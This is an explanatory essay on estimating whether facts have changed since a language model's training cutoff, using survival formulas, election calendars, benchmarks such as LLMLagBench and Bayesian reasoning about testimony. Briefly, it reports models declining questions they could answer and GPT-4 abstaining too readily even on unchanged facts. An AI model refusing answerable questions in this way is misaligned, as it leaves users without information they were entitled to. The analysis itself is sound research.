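# Scheduled and unanticipated change as a guide to judging claims about events after a language model's training cutoff

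## Training cutoffs and the two kinds of change

A large language model learns from a fixed body of text, and its training cutoff is the date after which that text covers little or nothing. The model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned, stay the same after training until the developer trains it again. For example, according to Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5.1*, the company's model of that name has a cutoff of June 2026, was released on 1 September 2026, and will not be retired before 1 September 2027. By then, people will be asking it about a world that has changed for more than a year since its cutoff.

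A post-cutoff claim is a statement, in a prompt or a retrieved document, about something said to have happened after the model's training cutoff. In the simplest case, a user mentions in passing that a minister has resigned. A user can also paste in a news article, or the software around the model can run a web search and add the results to the prompt. Developers sometimes supply such claims themselves. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites a reported system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) for a version of Claude with a November 2024 cutoff. The prompt included the news that Donald Trump had taken office on 20 January 2025.

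However a claim reaches the model, it arrives as text that may be true, mistaken, satirical or planted. For older events, the model can roughly check the claim against what it learned in training. If a sitting US president had died in 2019, the training data of a model trained on text up to 2026 would have mentioned the death many thousands of times, so the lack of any trace of it is strong evidence against the claim. This check doesn't work for events after the cutoff, because true events and invented ones have left equally little trace in the training data. The model can still use what it learned about how such events usually go to give the claim a starting probability, then raise or lower that probability according to the quality of the report.

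The model also needs to place the claim in time, and by default it treats the present as close to its cutoff. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave 13 base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) the opening words "In [year] there" and looked for the first year at which present and future verbs became more probable than past ones. On average, that year was within 0.85 years of the cutoff. Stating a different year in the prompt changed the answer to a direct question about the current year with 94.6% success, but changed the year implied by verb tense with only 1.7% success. A model told today's date can therefore repeat it correctly while still using verb tenses that fit its cutoff. Without a date in the prompt, a model can mistake an ordinary news report for one from the future.

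### A scale of predictability

A language model has no memory of any event after its training cutoff, but some claims about such events are more surprising than others. A scheduled change is one whose date could be known at least approximately from the training data, whether or not its outcome could. An unanticipated change is one whose date and nature could not be foreseen from the training data. Many events fall between the two, so the distinction is better treated as a scale than as a pair of categories.

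| What the training data give | Example | What stays open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date and outcome | Donald Trump's second term ends on 20 January 2029, and the constitution bars his election to a third | Whether he leaves sooner |
| Date, without the outcome | The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 | Who wins |
| Approximate date, from a cycle | The successor to an AI model or a phone | The day, the name, the features |
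| A rate, without a date | A resignation, a death, a football club dismissing its coach | Who, and when |
| No useful precedent | A gunman killing the head of a large US health insurer outside a New York hotel, in December 2024 | Nearly everything |

Even the changes in the top row can have uncertain dates. A president can die or resign before the term runs out, so a term limit gives only the latest date for the change. Other announcements give the earliest date. Anthropic will not retire Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, before 9 June 2027, according to its specification page, *Claude Fable 5*. A report that the company had retired it in March 2027 would therefore be odd, but a July retirement would be unremarkable.

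Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June 2026 as the cutoff for all four models in the company's autumn 2026 line-up. Their training data could therefore include the election calendar and early polls for the midterms, but not the results. A claim that Americans voted on 3 November needs almost no evidence from the report that makes it. A claim that a particular party won the Senate needs some, and a claim that the government called off the vote would need a great deal.

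Product releases are harder to predict precisely. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 twelve weeks later, on 1 September. Anthropic has since added Fable 5.2 to its list. Text from mid-June 2026 would support a guess that a successor to Fable 5 would follow within months, but it might not indicate the exact date.

For resignations, deaths and dismissals, the training data don't give even an approximate date, but they do show how often such events happen. How much that helps depends on how specific the claim is. In a league of twenty football clubs, at least one will almost certainly dismiss its coach during a season, but a particular coach is unlikely to be dismissed in a particular week. The case in the bottom row of the table, the killing of Brian Thompson of UnitedHealthcare, differs only in degree. Murders and changes of chief executive both have known rates, but neither rate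 gives a useful probability for his killing.

An earlier attempt to sort future events used only how often facts change. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues' *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) set out to test models on "expected versus unexpected changes in the future", with questions about facts that change frequently, rarely or never. These categories don't separate scheduled changes from unscheduled ones. A president and a football coach may both last four years on average, but only the president's departure date is set long in advance.

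A single event can also involve both kinds of change. Ukraine was due to hold a presidential election in March 2019, and that date would have been in the training data of a model with a cutoff at the end of 2017. Little in that data would have pointed to the winner, Volodymyr Zelensky, a comedian who had never held office. A report of his victory combines a change of president at about the scheduled time, which is easy to believe, with the name of an outsider, which is much harder to believe. A reasoner who treats the whole report as scheduled change will accept the name too easily, and one who treats it all as unanticipated may doubt that the election took place.

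### How LLMLagBench separated the two kinds

The distinction matters when testing where a model's knowledge stops, because a correct answer about a foreseeable event is weak evidence that the training data covers it. Paleka and colleagues found an example in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with a stated cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it answered with the correct date, 15 November. The press was already discussing a November visit by Xi in October, and Paleka and colleagues accept that the model may have guessed the date rather than learned it from later training data.

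To avoid such cases, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, built a test from questions that nobody could have answered before the news reported the events. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, write about 8,400 candidate questions from selected stories. They then reviewed the candidates by hand and kept 1,713. Despite detailed instructions, DeepSeek-V3 still produced questions about regular events and about outcomes that earlier news had already reported.

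The rejected questions included the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021, which is 5 May every year, and the winner of the 2021 Grand National, which was drawn from news in April 2022, a year after the race. One question that met the criteria was when Disney announced Bob Iger's return as chief executive (20 November 2022). Companies replace their chief executives at some steady rate, but no schedule showed that Disney would do so that day or that it would choose someone who had already left the job.

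Pęzik and colleagues accepted a question about the score of a match between Andy Murray and Matteo Berrettini at the Australian Open of January 2023. The tournament was scheduled, but they accepted the question because the score was not predictable. They rejected a question about the date of Queen Elizabeth II's state funeral because it came from a story dated two days before the ceremony, when the funeral was already scheduled. A month earlier, the Queen was still alive and no one could have named the date. An event's place on the scale therefore depends on the model's cutoff, and the same claim can be predictable for one model but not for another whose cutoff is a few weeks earlier.

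The filter is imperfect, as Pęzik and colleagues admit. A question about who won a tennis semi-final between two named players has only two possible answers, so a model that knows nothing about the match will be right half the time. The cut from 8,400 to 1,713 questions also doesn't measure how much of the news is foreseeable, because some questions were removed for other reasons, such as being answerable from general knowledge.

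Economic statistics need a different filter because they are published on regular dates and their values often barely change. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,226 dated US facts from economic series such as inflation, share prices, and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. A model could pick the right option for 47% of the numerical facts by repeating the previous month's value, so they excluded those facts when measuring knowledge. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, so they gave rises, cuts and unchanged months equal weight in the score to prevent a model from doing well by always answering "unchanged".

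### Cutoffs are blurred

*LLMLagBench* asks a model roughly seven questions for each week of news, grades each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one, and uses a statistical method called changepoint detection to find the dates at which the average grade shifts. Even with predictable questions excluded, many models have more than one such date, so their good answers don't simply stop at the cutoff.

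For Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, the breaks fall in February 2023 and December 2024. The average score is 1.25 before the first break, 0.93 between the two and 0.05 after the second. The share of questions that the model declined to answer rises from 28.7% to 46.8% and then to 95.1%. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the main round of training may have ended in early 2023, with a smaller amount of later text added afterwards, though this is an inference from the pattern of scores. Their comparison lists the stated cutoff as January 2025, while an Anthropic help page from 2025 gives March 2025 as the end of the training data. There are therefore at least three candidate dates for the end of this model's knowledge. For nearly two years before the last break, the model also declined to answer almost half of the questions about news that its training data nominally covered.

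The online *LLMLagBench* leaderboard kept by Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues includes newer models, for which the breaks also often come before the stated cutoff date.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Breaks in *LLMLagBench* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | August 2022, January 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | January 2025 | December 2024 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | June 2024, October 2024 |
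| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |

Average monthly scores can fall gradually before a model's stated cutoff. Claude Opus 4.5 averages 1.50 on events of December 2024, then 1.09, 0.62 and 0.21 for the next three months, and reaches zero for June 2025, two months before its stated cutoff. This is probably partly because people keep writing about an event for years, so the last months before any cutoff have had the least written about them. Scores can also stay above zero for events after the stated cutoff. GPT-5 averages 0.36 on events of October 2024, after its stated cutoff of 30 September, compared with 1.86 for May of that year.

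A model can score low on questions about recent events even when it has the knowledge, because developers train models to decline such questions. In the test by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5 picked the right value for 61% of the facts it had marked as unknown, compared with about 27% expected by chance. A model's statement that it has no record of something is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, even for events well before the cutoff.

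The point where a model's knowledge ends also varies by subject. For GPT-5, Qian and colleagues put the end of its knowledge of economic facts in the third quarter of 2024, in line with the stated cutoff. For Llama-3.3-70B they put it in mid-2021, well before either of the breaks that *LLMLagBench* finds for the same model on news. Differences in method may explain some of this gap, but models also plausibly learn a widely reported event more thoroughly than one month's exchange rate. Jia's *HindsightBench* (2026), which tests whether models use hindsight when they reason about past decisions, handles the problem by measuring the cutoff on the same task as the behaviour under study.

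Some developers now acknowledge that training cutoffs are blurry. Anthropic lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, separately from the date its training data end. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the data. For Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026.

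Independent tests do not yet cover that last figure. The questions in *LLMLagBench* stop in October 2025, so they cannot locate a break in 2026. The facts in the test by Qian and colleagues run to September 2026, but GPT-5 and the other frontier models they tried all date from 2025 or earlier. If the newer models' knowledge fades as Claude Opus 4.5's did, they also know little about the months before June 2026. A model may then know no more about an event in April 2026 than about one in August, and not having heard of the April event is no longer a sound reason to reject a report of it.

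## Estimating the chance that a fact has changed

Suppose a user tells a model that a prime minister has left office. Before considering how reliable the report is, the model can estimate how likely the prime minister was to have left by now. Statisticians call this probability the prior. For a fact that can change over time, the prior depends on how often such facts change and which scheduled dates for change have passed since the training cutoff.

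### The survival formula

The base rate of change is how often facts of a given kind change in a given period. The hazard is the instantaneous rate at which a fact that still holds stops holding. If the hazard is a constant λ per year, we can find the chance that a fact lasts t years by dividing those years into n short steps. The fact lasts through each step with a probability of about 1 − λt/n, and through all of them with a probability of about (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the steps get shorter, this approaches exp(−λt).

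Scheduled dates need a separate term, because at an election the risk arrives all at once. Let q be the chance that the fact changes on the date, given that it has held until then. Survival falls by a factor of 1 − q when the date passes, and again for each later date:

S(t) = exp(−λt) × (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × …

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a prime minister has a hazard of 0.08 a year from death, resignation and party revolts. A year and a half has passed since the cutoff, and an election fell in that time. Polls in the training data suggest an even contest, so q = 0.5. The first term is exp(−0.12), or 0.887, and the election halves it to 0.443. The chance that someone else now holds the office is about 56%. Without the election, it would be 11%.

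For a president at a term limit, q is close to 1, but it shouldn't be exactly 1, since a government can amend or ignore the constitution. With q = 0.99, the chance of change is 99.1%, and the value of λ hardly affects it.

In this calculation λ covers only departures outside the schedule. Setting λ to one divided by the average tenure would count election defeats twice, because the average tenure already reflects them and multiplying by 1 − q counts them again. US voters choose senators on 3 November 2026, but the winners take their seats in January 2027, so the factor 1 − q applies from November when the question is who won, and from January when it is who holds the seat.

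S(t) is the chance that a fact has held without a break. Facts sometimes stop being true and later become true again, as when Bob Iger returned to run Disney, so the chance that the old answer is right is slightly higher than S(t).

### When the present date is unknown

These estimates require a value for t, which a model doesn't have if its prompt contains no date. The base models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested placed the present close to their cutoffs. This is equivalent to setting t near zero, which makes almost any change look unlikely.

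A better approach is to average over the possible current dates. Suppose the same prime minister faces an election one year after the cutoff, and the current date is equally likely to be any day from six months to two and a half years after the cutoff. There is a three in four chance that the election has happened, and averaging S(t) over the range gives a 44% chance of change. Using only the middle of the range, 1.5 years, gives 56%, which is too high because it treats the election as certainly past. Using the earliest date gives 4%. Without an election, averaging would barely matter (11.2%, against 11.3% for the midpoint), so nearly all the difficulty comes from not knowing which scheduled dates have passed.

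Release schedules narrow the range of t, the time between a model's training cutoff and the question. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 reached the public two months after its cutoff, so t is at least two months for any question from a member of the public.

The starting point of t is also uncertain, because cutoffs are blurred. For Claude Opus 4.5, the last break in *LLMLagBench* comes seven months before the stated cutoff. At a hazard of 0.08 per year, counting from the break instead adds only about five percentage points to the estimated chance of change. But if an evenly matched election fell in those seven months, the model might not have learned the result, and leaving the election out could shift the estimate by nearly fifty points.

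### Where the rates come from

The estimate of λ for an office is the number of unscheduled departures divided by the total years served, added up over many holders. Sixteen such departures in 200 years would give 0.08 a year. For most other facts, nobody keeps a list of changes, and the obvious substitute is the edit history of a database or an encyclopedia.

Edit histories overstate the hazard, often by a lot. In *How Stable is Knowledge Base Knowledge?*, Shrinivasan and Razniewski (2022) examined Wikidata, a database of facts that anyone can edit. In 2018, the entry for the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo had 27 changes to its properties. Two reflected real events, such as his move to Juventus, and the rest were late additions (his father's name) or corrections (his height, from 185 cm to 185.4 cm). They also checked by hand a sample of 200 from the 4,429 changes made in 2020 to the entries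 of 2,533 Premier League footballers. Only 9% reflected real change. The share was 17% for a player's team and zero for the country he plays for. A hazard estimated directly from the edit log would have been about eleven times too high for the whole sample.

The same warning applies to the longest list of measured lifetimes in recent work. In *Not All Memories Age the Same*, Karhade (2026) followed statements in 107 Wikipedia articles across sampled revisions and recorded how long each lasted before a noticeably different one replaced it. The median was 43 days for an article's opening sentence and about ten years for a field in an infobox, the panel of key facts beside the text. The difference is informative, but the 43-day figure mostly reflects how often editors rewrite opening sentences.

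Even when the counts are accurate, the estimated rate of change depends on which class of cases is counted. A prime minister over seventy who leads a minority coalition can be counted among all heads of government, leaders of minority coalitions, or politicians over seventy, and each class has its own rate. Philosophers and statisticians call the difficulty of choosing among such classes the reference-class problem. A narrower class resembles the case more closely but has fewer examples, so its rate is less reliable.

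A common compromise is to start from the rate for the broad class and move towards the rate for the narrow class as evidence builds up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that heads of government in general make unscheduled departures at a rate of 0.08 a year, and that leaders of minority coalitions have made three in ten years of office, a rate of 0.30. If we count the broad rate as 25 years of observation with two departures, pooling gives five departures in 35 years, or 0.14 a year. Over eighteen months, the chance of an unscheduled departure is 11% at the broad rate, 36% at the narrow rate and 19% at the pooled rate. The figure of 25 years is a judgement about how much the classes differ, and with enough data one can estimate it. Karhade's model does something like this at three levels: the type of fact, the setting, and the individual person or article.

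A fact's history can help estimate the chance that it has changed again. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) tracked a registry of software tools that language models can call, over 89 days. Of the tool servers whose entries changed in the first half of the period, 31.2% changed again in the second half, compared with 4.4% of those that had been stable. These figures cover only servers present in both halves, which made up 18.4% of the registry by the end. The descriptions of newly added servers changed at roughly five to ten times the rate of older ones, so applying the older entries' rate of change to the whole registry would have underestimated how often descriptions changed.

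In Wikidata, by contrast, Shrinivasan and Razniewski found the number of past edits useless for spotting properties that change in the real world. The two results are compatible because the text of the description is itself what matters in the registry, whereas most Wikidata edits are repairs rather than updates to reflect real-world changes. Past edits therefore help predict future change only if they record the kind of change being predicted.

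### Time already served

A constant hazard implies that time served is irrelevant: a prime minister of six years' standing is exactly as likely to leave next month as one who arrived last week. The Weibull distribution relaxes this with a shape parameter κ:

S(t) = exp(−(t/τ)^κ)

Here τ sets the time scale. When κ = 1 the hazard is constant, at 1/τ. When κ is below 1 the hazard falls with age, and when κ is above 1 it rises. For someone who has already served s years, the chance of lasting t more is S(s + t)/S(s). With τ = 12.5 years, which matches the earlier hazard of 0.08, the chance of an unscheduled departure within eighteen months looks like this (all numbers invented):

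| Shape | Newly in office | Six years in office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| κ = 0.5 (falling hazard) | 29% | 8% |
| κ = 1 (constant hazard) | 11% | 11% |
| κ = 1.5 (rising hazard) | 4% | 12% |

Karhade fitted this curve to groups of statements from Wikipedia and found κ between 0.17 and 0.35 in all six groups with enough replacements to measure. In simulated patient records, nine of the ten groups also had a falling hazard. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, with κ = 1.48, which Karhade attributes to courses of treatment ending on a fixed schedule. That group held only 64 records, but the explanation fits the distinction between scheduled and unanticipated change.

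The hazard in a group can fall over time even if no individual fact becomes more secure with age. Suppose half the facts in a group have a constant hazard of 1 a year and the other half have a constant hazard of 0.02. In the first year, 33% of the facts change. After three years, most of the volatile half have changed, and only 5% of the remaining facts change in the following year. This hardly matters for prediction, because long survival is still a sign that a fact belongs to the stable half. But the inference from long survival to stability fails for an office with a fixed term, since each year served brings the end of the term closer.

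### Predicting how long facts last

*Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) appears to have been the first paper to build estimates of whether a fact has changed into a question-answering system. It defined the task of fact duration prediction, in which a model reads a statement and predicts how long it stays true. For example, "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens" has a duration of four years.

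BERT, a small language model, was trained on two sources. One was TimeQA, which covers 70 kinds of changing fact from Wikidata and gave 11,708 training examples, each with a duration measured from the start of one answer to the start of the next. The other was a set of 24,089 news sentences that mention a length of time, such as a report of a goalkeeper signing a twelve-month contract. The best systems predicted 65% of durations to within three years, compared with 11% for always guessing the average. The overall error was still about eight years because some predictions were very far off.

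They multiply the system's confidence in its answer by the predicted probability that the fact lasts at least as long as the time between training and the question. This probability serves as S(t), with the curve learned from data instead of assumed.

The test used 322 questions from SituatedQA, a dataset with correct answers for both 2018 and 2021. The answers to 157 of them had changed. The test covered two systems trained on the 2018 answers. T5 answers from its weights, and DPR looks up passages in a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. T5's accuracy fell from 36.0% to 17.4% and DPR's from 37.9% to 17.1%, while their confidence stayed high. The test measured success by calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence.

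| Adjustment to confidence | T5 | DPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.265 | 0.433 |
| The same cut for every answer | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Discount by predicted duration | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Zero for every answer known to have changed | 0.116 | 0.172 |

The discount roughly halves the error. (Zhang and Choi report a reduction of 50–60% in their introduction, but these figures give 51% and 46%.) However, much of the gain comes from lowering confidence in every answer. A uniform cut of the same total size achieves nearly two thirds of the improvement for T5 and almost nine tenths for DPR. The rest comes from knowing which facts are volatile. This knowledge did little to help T5 rank its right answers above its wrong ones; its ranking score was 0.766 before the discount and 0.765 after.

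Zhang and Choi also put the questions to GPT-4, with a system prompt that gave its cutoff as September 2021 and the date as 12 May 2023. It abstained on 95% of the questions whose answers had changed and on 79% of those whose answers had not. They conclude that it abstained too readily, and the small gap between the two figures suggests that it was cautious whatever the question. But the changes they measured were between 2018 and 2021, while the changes GPT-4 could have missed were between September 2021 and May 2023. They also counted any mention of the cutoff as an abstention, so an answer with that caveat would have counted as one.

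Their method ignores when a fact began. It estimated that the answer to a question about Iceland's last volcanic eruption would stay true for ten years. Because the question came only three years after training, the system left its confidence unchanged, even though the eruption it had on record was from 2010 and the ten years had ended by 2020. The method would make the same mistake in 2021 about a US president who took office in January 2017. It would compare the four-year term with the three years since training and miss that the term had ended.

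Zhang and Choi acknowledge this and leave facts that change at regular intervals to future work. They also note that a fact which usually lasts a decade may change after one year, leaving the system wrongly confident. No estimate of this kind can avoid that error, because a fact given a 10% chance of having changed should turn out to have changed one time in ten.

### Decay rates and fixed dates

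Several systems from 2026 give each type of fact its own rate of decay. Most of them manage an assistant's memories of its user or rank retrieved documents, so they bear only indirectly on news. Their common finding is that a single rate for all facts works badly. *Some Memories Must Fade* (2026) uses five time scales because a single one either drops stable facts too early or keeps short-lived ones too long. In a test by Karhade on synthetic data, a uniform rate cut a ranking score from 0.274 to 0.015. Separate rates raised it to 0.260, still no better than using no decay.

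A separate rate for each type doesn't account for changes that come on fixed dates. If the invented prime minister faces an election every four years, the chance of lasting a full cycle is exp(−0.32) × 0.5, or 36%. A constant hazard of 0.253 a year with no election gives the same chance over four years. The table compares the two when the election falls one year after the cutoff.

| Time since cutoff | Chance of change, with the election date | Chance of change, smooth decay |
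| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 4% | 12% |
| The day before the election | 8% | 22% |
| The day after the result takes effect | 54% | 22% |
| 18 months | 56% | 32% |
| 3 years | 61% | 53% |

Smooth decay has the right average over the election cycle but is wrong at almost every point within it, so a reasoner who relies on it is too ready to believe in a change before the election and too slow to believe in one afterwards. A Weibull curve with a large κ can approximate a single fixed term if time is measured from the start of that term, but it can't reproduce a series of elections that the incumbent may win.

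Mullick and Tüzün (2026), in *Fortunate Recall*, prove a version of this point. Their example is two dentist appointments, both recorded yesterday in similar words. One is in two days and the other was thirty days ago. A score that depends only on wording and age must rank the two the same way whether the user asks about upcoming or past appointments, so it gets one of the two questions wrong. If both questions are equally common, it is wrong half the time.

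Their own system multiplies an exponential decay term by a separate term for the date of the event, which is close in form to the survival formula. But its decay rates are meant for ranking memories against one another, and can't be read as hazards. Facts about identity, such as where someone works, have a half-life of 19 days, which as a hazard would mean about thirteen changes of employer a year.

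In an experiment on 516 questions, Mullick and Tüzün removed the categories and their decay rates but kept the event dates and the rules for replacing or retracting a fact. The system retrieved the right facts about as often as before. Made-up or outdated answers doubled, from 12.0% to 24.2%, but that effect was not confirmed on a benchmark that others had built. Dates and explicit replacements therefore seem to provide most of the benefit, and the added benefit of category rates is less certain. The test covered personal facts such as appointments and food preferences, so the results may differ for facts about who holds an office.

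Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Chronofy*, fitted an exponential rate for each type of fact and found that the best values ranged from 0 for medical diagnoses to 10 for political events. They accept that the exponential form cannot capture "sudden regime shifts". Their score for how current the evidence was did no better than chance at identifying wrong answers in a test of 897 news questions, but all the passages in that test were already relevant, so there was little for the score to distinguish.

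It is simplest to handle scheduled and unanticipated change separately. A prompt in *STALE* (2026), a benchmark for outdated memories, tells a model to compute the exact expiry date when a statement gives a duration, such as six weeks, and otherwise to use common sense about how long such a condition lasts. The same approach would work for news, with the model looking first for a date and, if there isn't one, using the rate at which that kind of fact changes.

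### Many rare events add up

The calculations so far concern one fact at a time, but for unanticipated change, the total across many possible events also matters. Suppose there are a thousand possible shocks, such as a coup in a given country or the sudden death of a given leader, each independent of the others and each with a 0.2% chance of happening in a year. The chance that none happens is 0.998 to the power of 1,000, or about 14%, so the chance of at least one within the year is about 86%. The expected number is two, and three or more will happen in roughly one year out of three.

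A model can therefore be confident that something on the list has happened since its cutoff while giving each item a probability of 0.2%. An assumption that nothing on the list has happened is probably wrong, and after eighteen months, at the same rates, it has only about a 5% chance of being right.

Real shocks are not independent, since a war or a financial crisis can topple several governments at once. The expected number is still two a year, but the events are concentrated in fewer years, so the chance of at least one in a given year is lower than 86%. A year that has already had one shock is also more likely to have others.

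The same addition applies to ordinary facts. If a model has learned the names of 10,000 office-holders, each with a hazard of 0.08 a year and no election due, then after eighteen months each name is still 89% likely to be right, but about 1,130 of them are out of date.

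## From the chance of change to belief in a report

Suppose a user tells a model that a particular politician has become prime minister since its training cutoff. The survival formula and the election calendar give the chance that someone new holds the office. The model must still estimate the chance that the new prime minister is this politician, and how far the user's word should raise that chance.

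Bayes' rule shows how far a report should move a belief. It is simplest to apply to odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 80% means odds of 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Miracles*, an article on whether testimony can establish extraordinary events, gives the rule in symbols. In words, it is:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

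The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a news site has a 60% chance of carrying a story if it is true and a 3% chance if it is false. The ratio is 60/3, or 20, so finding the story there multiplies the odds that it is true by 20. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

### Two worked cases

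The prior for a specific claim is the chance of any change multiplied by the chance of this outcome given a change. For the invented prime minister who faced an evenly matched election, the chance of change after eighteen months was 56%. If, based on the training data, the named politician has a 40% chance of taking over if there is a change, the prior is 0.56 × 0.4, or 22%, which is equivalent to odds of 0.29. A report with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the odds to 5.8, or a probability of about 85%.

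The same report also makes it more likely that the prime minister changed at all. Suppose the site is equally unlikely to name this politician by mistake whether somebody else won or the old prime minister stayed on. The remaining 15% then splits into about 6% for a different successor and 8% for no change, so the chance of some change rises from 56% to 92%. The model can therefore be more confident that its old answer is out of date than that the new name is right.

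A shock, such as the sudden death of a particular leader, might have a prior probability of 0.2%, or odds of about 0.002. A report with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the odds to 0.04, which is a probability of only about 4%. With a ratio of 2,000, the odds become 4 and the probability is 80%.

| Claim (all figures invented) | Prior | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
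| The favourite has taken over, after an election | 22% | 20 | 85% |
| The favourite has taken over, with no election due | 4.5% | 20 | 49% |
| An outsider has taken over, after an election | 0.6% | 20 | 10% |
| A particular leader has died suddenly | 0.2% | 20 | 4% |
| A particular leader has died suddenly | 0.2% | 2,000 | 80% |

The second row uses the 11% chance of change without an election and keeps the 40% for the named politician. The report is as good as in the first row, but the claim is about as likely to be false as true. The difference comes entirely from knowing that an election was due in the first row.

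A claim becomes more likely than not once the likelihood ratio exceeds the odds against it. For the favourite after an election, a ratio of 3.5 is enough, and a casual remark from a user who follows politics may well provide that. For the sudden death, the ratio must be about 500. To reach 2,000, a source with a 60% chance of reporting the death if it happened must have only a 0.03% chance of reporting it if it didn't. That is plausible for a careful newspaper announcing the death of a head of state under its own reporter's name, but not for an anonymous post. Whether 85% or 80% is high enough to act on depends on how much harm an error would do.

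### Hume, Price and the lottery

The 10% for the outsider looks too low. Voters sometimes elect outsiders, and people who read about it in a decent newspaper believe it at once. An eighteenth-century dispute between the philosophers David Hume and Richard Price helps explain why they are right to do so. *Hume's Abject Failure* (Earman, 2000) reprints both men's texts and a later calculation by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace.

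In "Of Miracles" (1748), Hume argued that we trust testimony only because experience has shown us that reports usually match the facts. When a witness reports something unusual, our experience of honest witnesses gives us reason to believe the report, but our experience of the world gives us reason to doubt it. The testimony therefore loses force in proportion to how unusual the event is. Because a miracle contradicts all experience, Hume concluded that testimony could establish one only if its falsehood would be even more miraculous.

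Hume does not count the sudden death of a man in good health as a miracle, because people have often seen it happen. Nearly all the shocks a model might hear about after its cutoff are of this kind. Any particular coup, assassination or collapse of a large company is improbable, but the training data describe many of each. Hume's case against miracles is therefore no reason to treat such reports as unbelievable. His claim that testimony becomes weaker evidence as the reported event gets stranger would still apply, if it is right.

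Price, who had prepared Thomas Bayes's essay on probability for publication, replied in his *Four Dissertations* that people constantly believe reports of events that were hugely improbable beforehand. The odds against any particular lottery result are enormous, yet an ordinary report of the result convinces everyone. He also imagined a newspaper that is right two times in three and prints nine uncommon facts, such as a birth of triplets or a death by lightning. A reader who rejected all nine because each is rarer than a newspaper error would be treating a paper that is right six times in nine as never right. He concluded that improbabilities "do not lessen the capacity of testimony to report truth".

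Laplace's calculation shows when Price is correct. Officials draw one number from a thousand, and a witness who is wrong one time in ten announces number 79. If 79 was drawn, the chance of this announcement is 0.9. If another number was drawn, the witness must be wrong (0.1) and pick 79 from the 999 false numbers, so the chance is 0.1/999. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.1/999, or 8,991. Multiplying this by the prior odds of 1 to 999 gives odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%, which is the witness's usual accuracy. The answer would be the same with a million numbers in the lottery, because the chance of falsely announcing 79 would shrink in the same proportion as the odds of drawing it.

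In one of Laplace's variations, the witness has a stake in number 79 and names it in one out of every nine false announcements. In another, the urn holds one white ball and 999 black ones, and the witness announces white. A witness who is wrong about a black ball can only say "white", so the probability of that false report when a black ball is drawn is the full 0.1.

| Announcement | Prior | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the report |
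| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number 79, errors spread evenly | 0.1% | 8,991 | 90% |
| Number 79, a favourite of the witness | 0.1% | 81 | 7.5% |
| The white ball | 0.1% | 9 | 0.9% |

All three rows use the same prior and the same error rate for the witness, so the results differ only because of how often a false report takes this particular form. Price was wrong to think that an event reported by an honest witness is always as probable as the witness is reliable. He claimed that if someone who is wrong one time in ten reports drawing the single black ball from a heap with 99 white ones, the odds are nine to one that he drew it. By Laplace's method, the probability is one in twelve. Earman concludes that an event's improbability weakens testimony, as Hume held, in cases like the urn but not in cases like the lottery.

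The name of a new prime minister is usually closer to a lottery number, in that a site is unlikely to report that particular name by mistake, which mostly offsets the improbability of the name itself. The table of worked cases gave the outsider a ratio of 20, which assumes that the site has a 3% chance of wrongly naming that one person. Suppose instead that the site has a 3% chance of naming the wrong person, spread evenly over thirty politicians. The chance of a false report about the outsider is then 0.1%, the ratio is 600, and belief rises from 0.6% to 77%.

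This works only if errors are spread evenly. If the outsider is a famous comedian, as Volodymyr Zelensky was before Ukraine's 2019 election, jokers and hoaxers will pick him more often than they pick a junior minister. If a third of the site's false stories name him, the ratio falls to 60 and belief to 25%. Hume observed that people enjoy surprise and wonder, and so are readier to tell and believe marvellous stories. False reports of sensational events are therefore also more common than chance would suggest.

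Price agreed with this part of Hume's case. He noted that we would believe at once that number 1500 was the first drawn in a lottery, but hesitate over number 1, though the two are equally improbable. Someone inventing a story has a reason to choose number 1. Similarly, if friends have bet that a certain number will be drawn first, they should doubt a man who knows of the bet and reports that it was, but believe a stranger who doesn't. A model can likewise consider whether anything except the truth would have led the source of a news report to choose a particular detail. An invented story about a head of state is likely to involve a death, a scandal or a coup, and unlikely to give the correct middle name of a new deputy transport minister.

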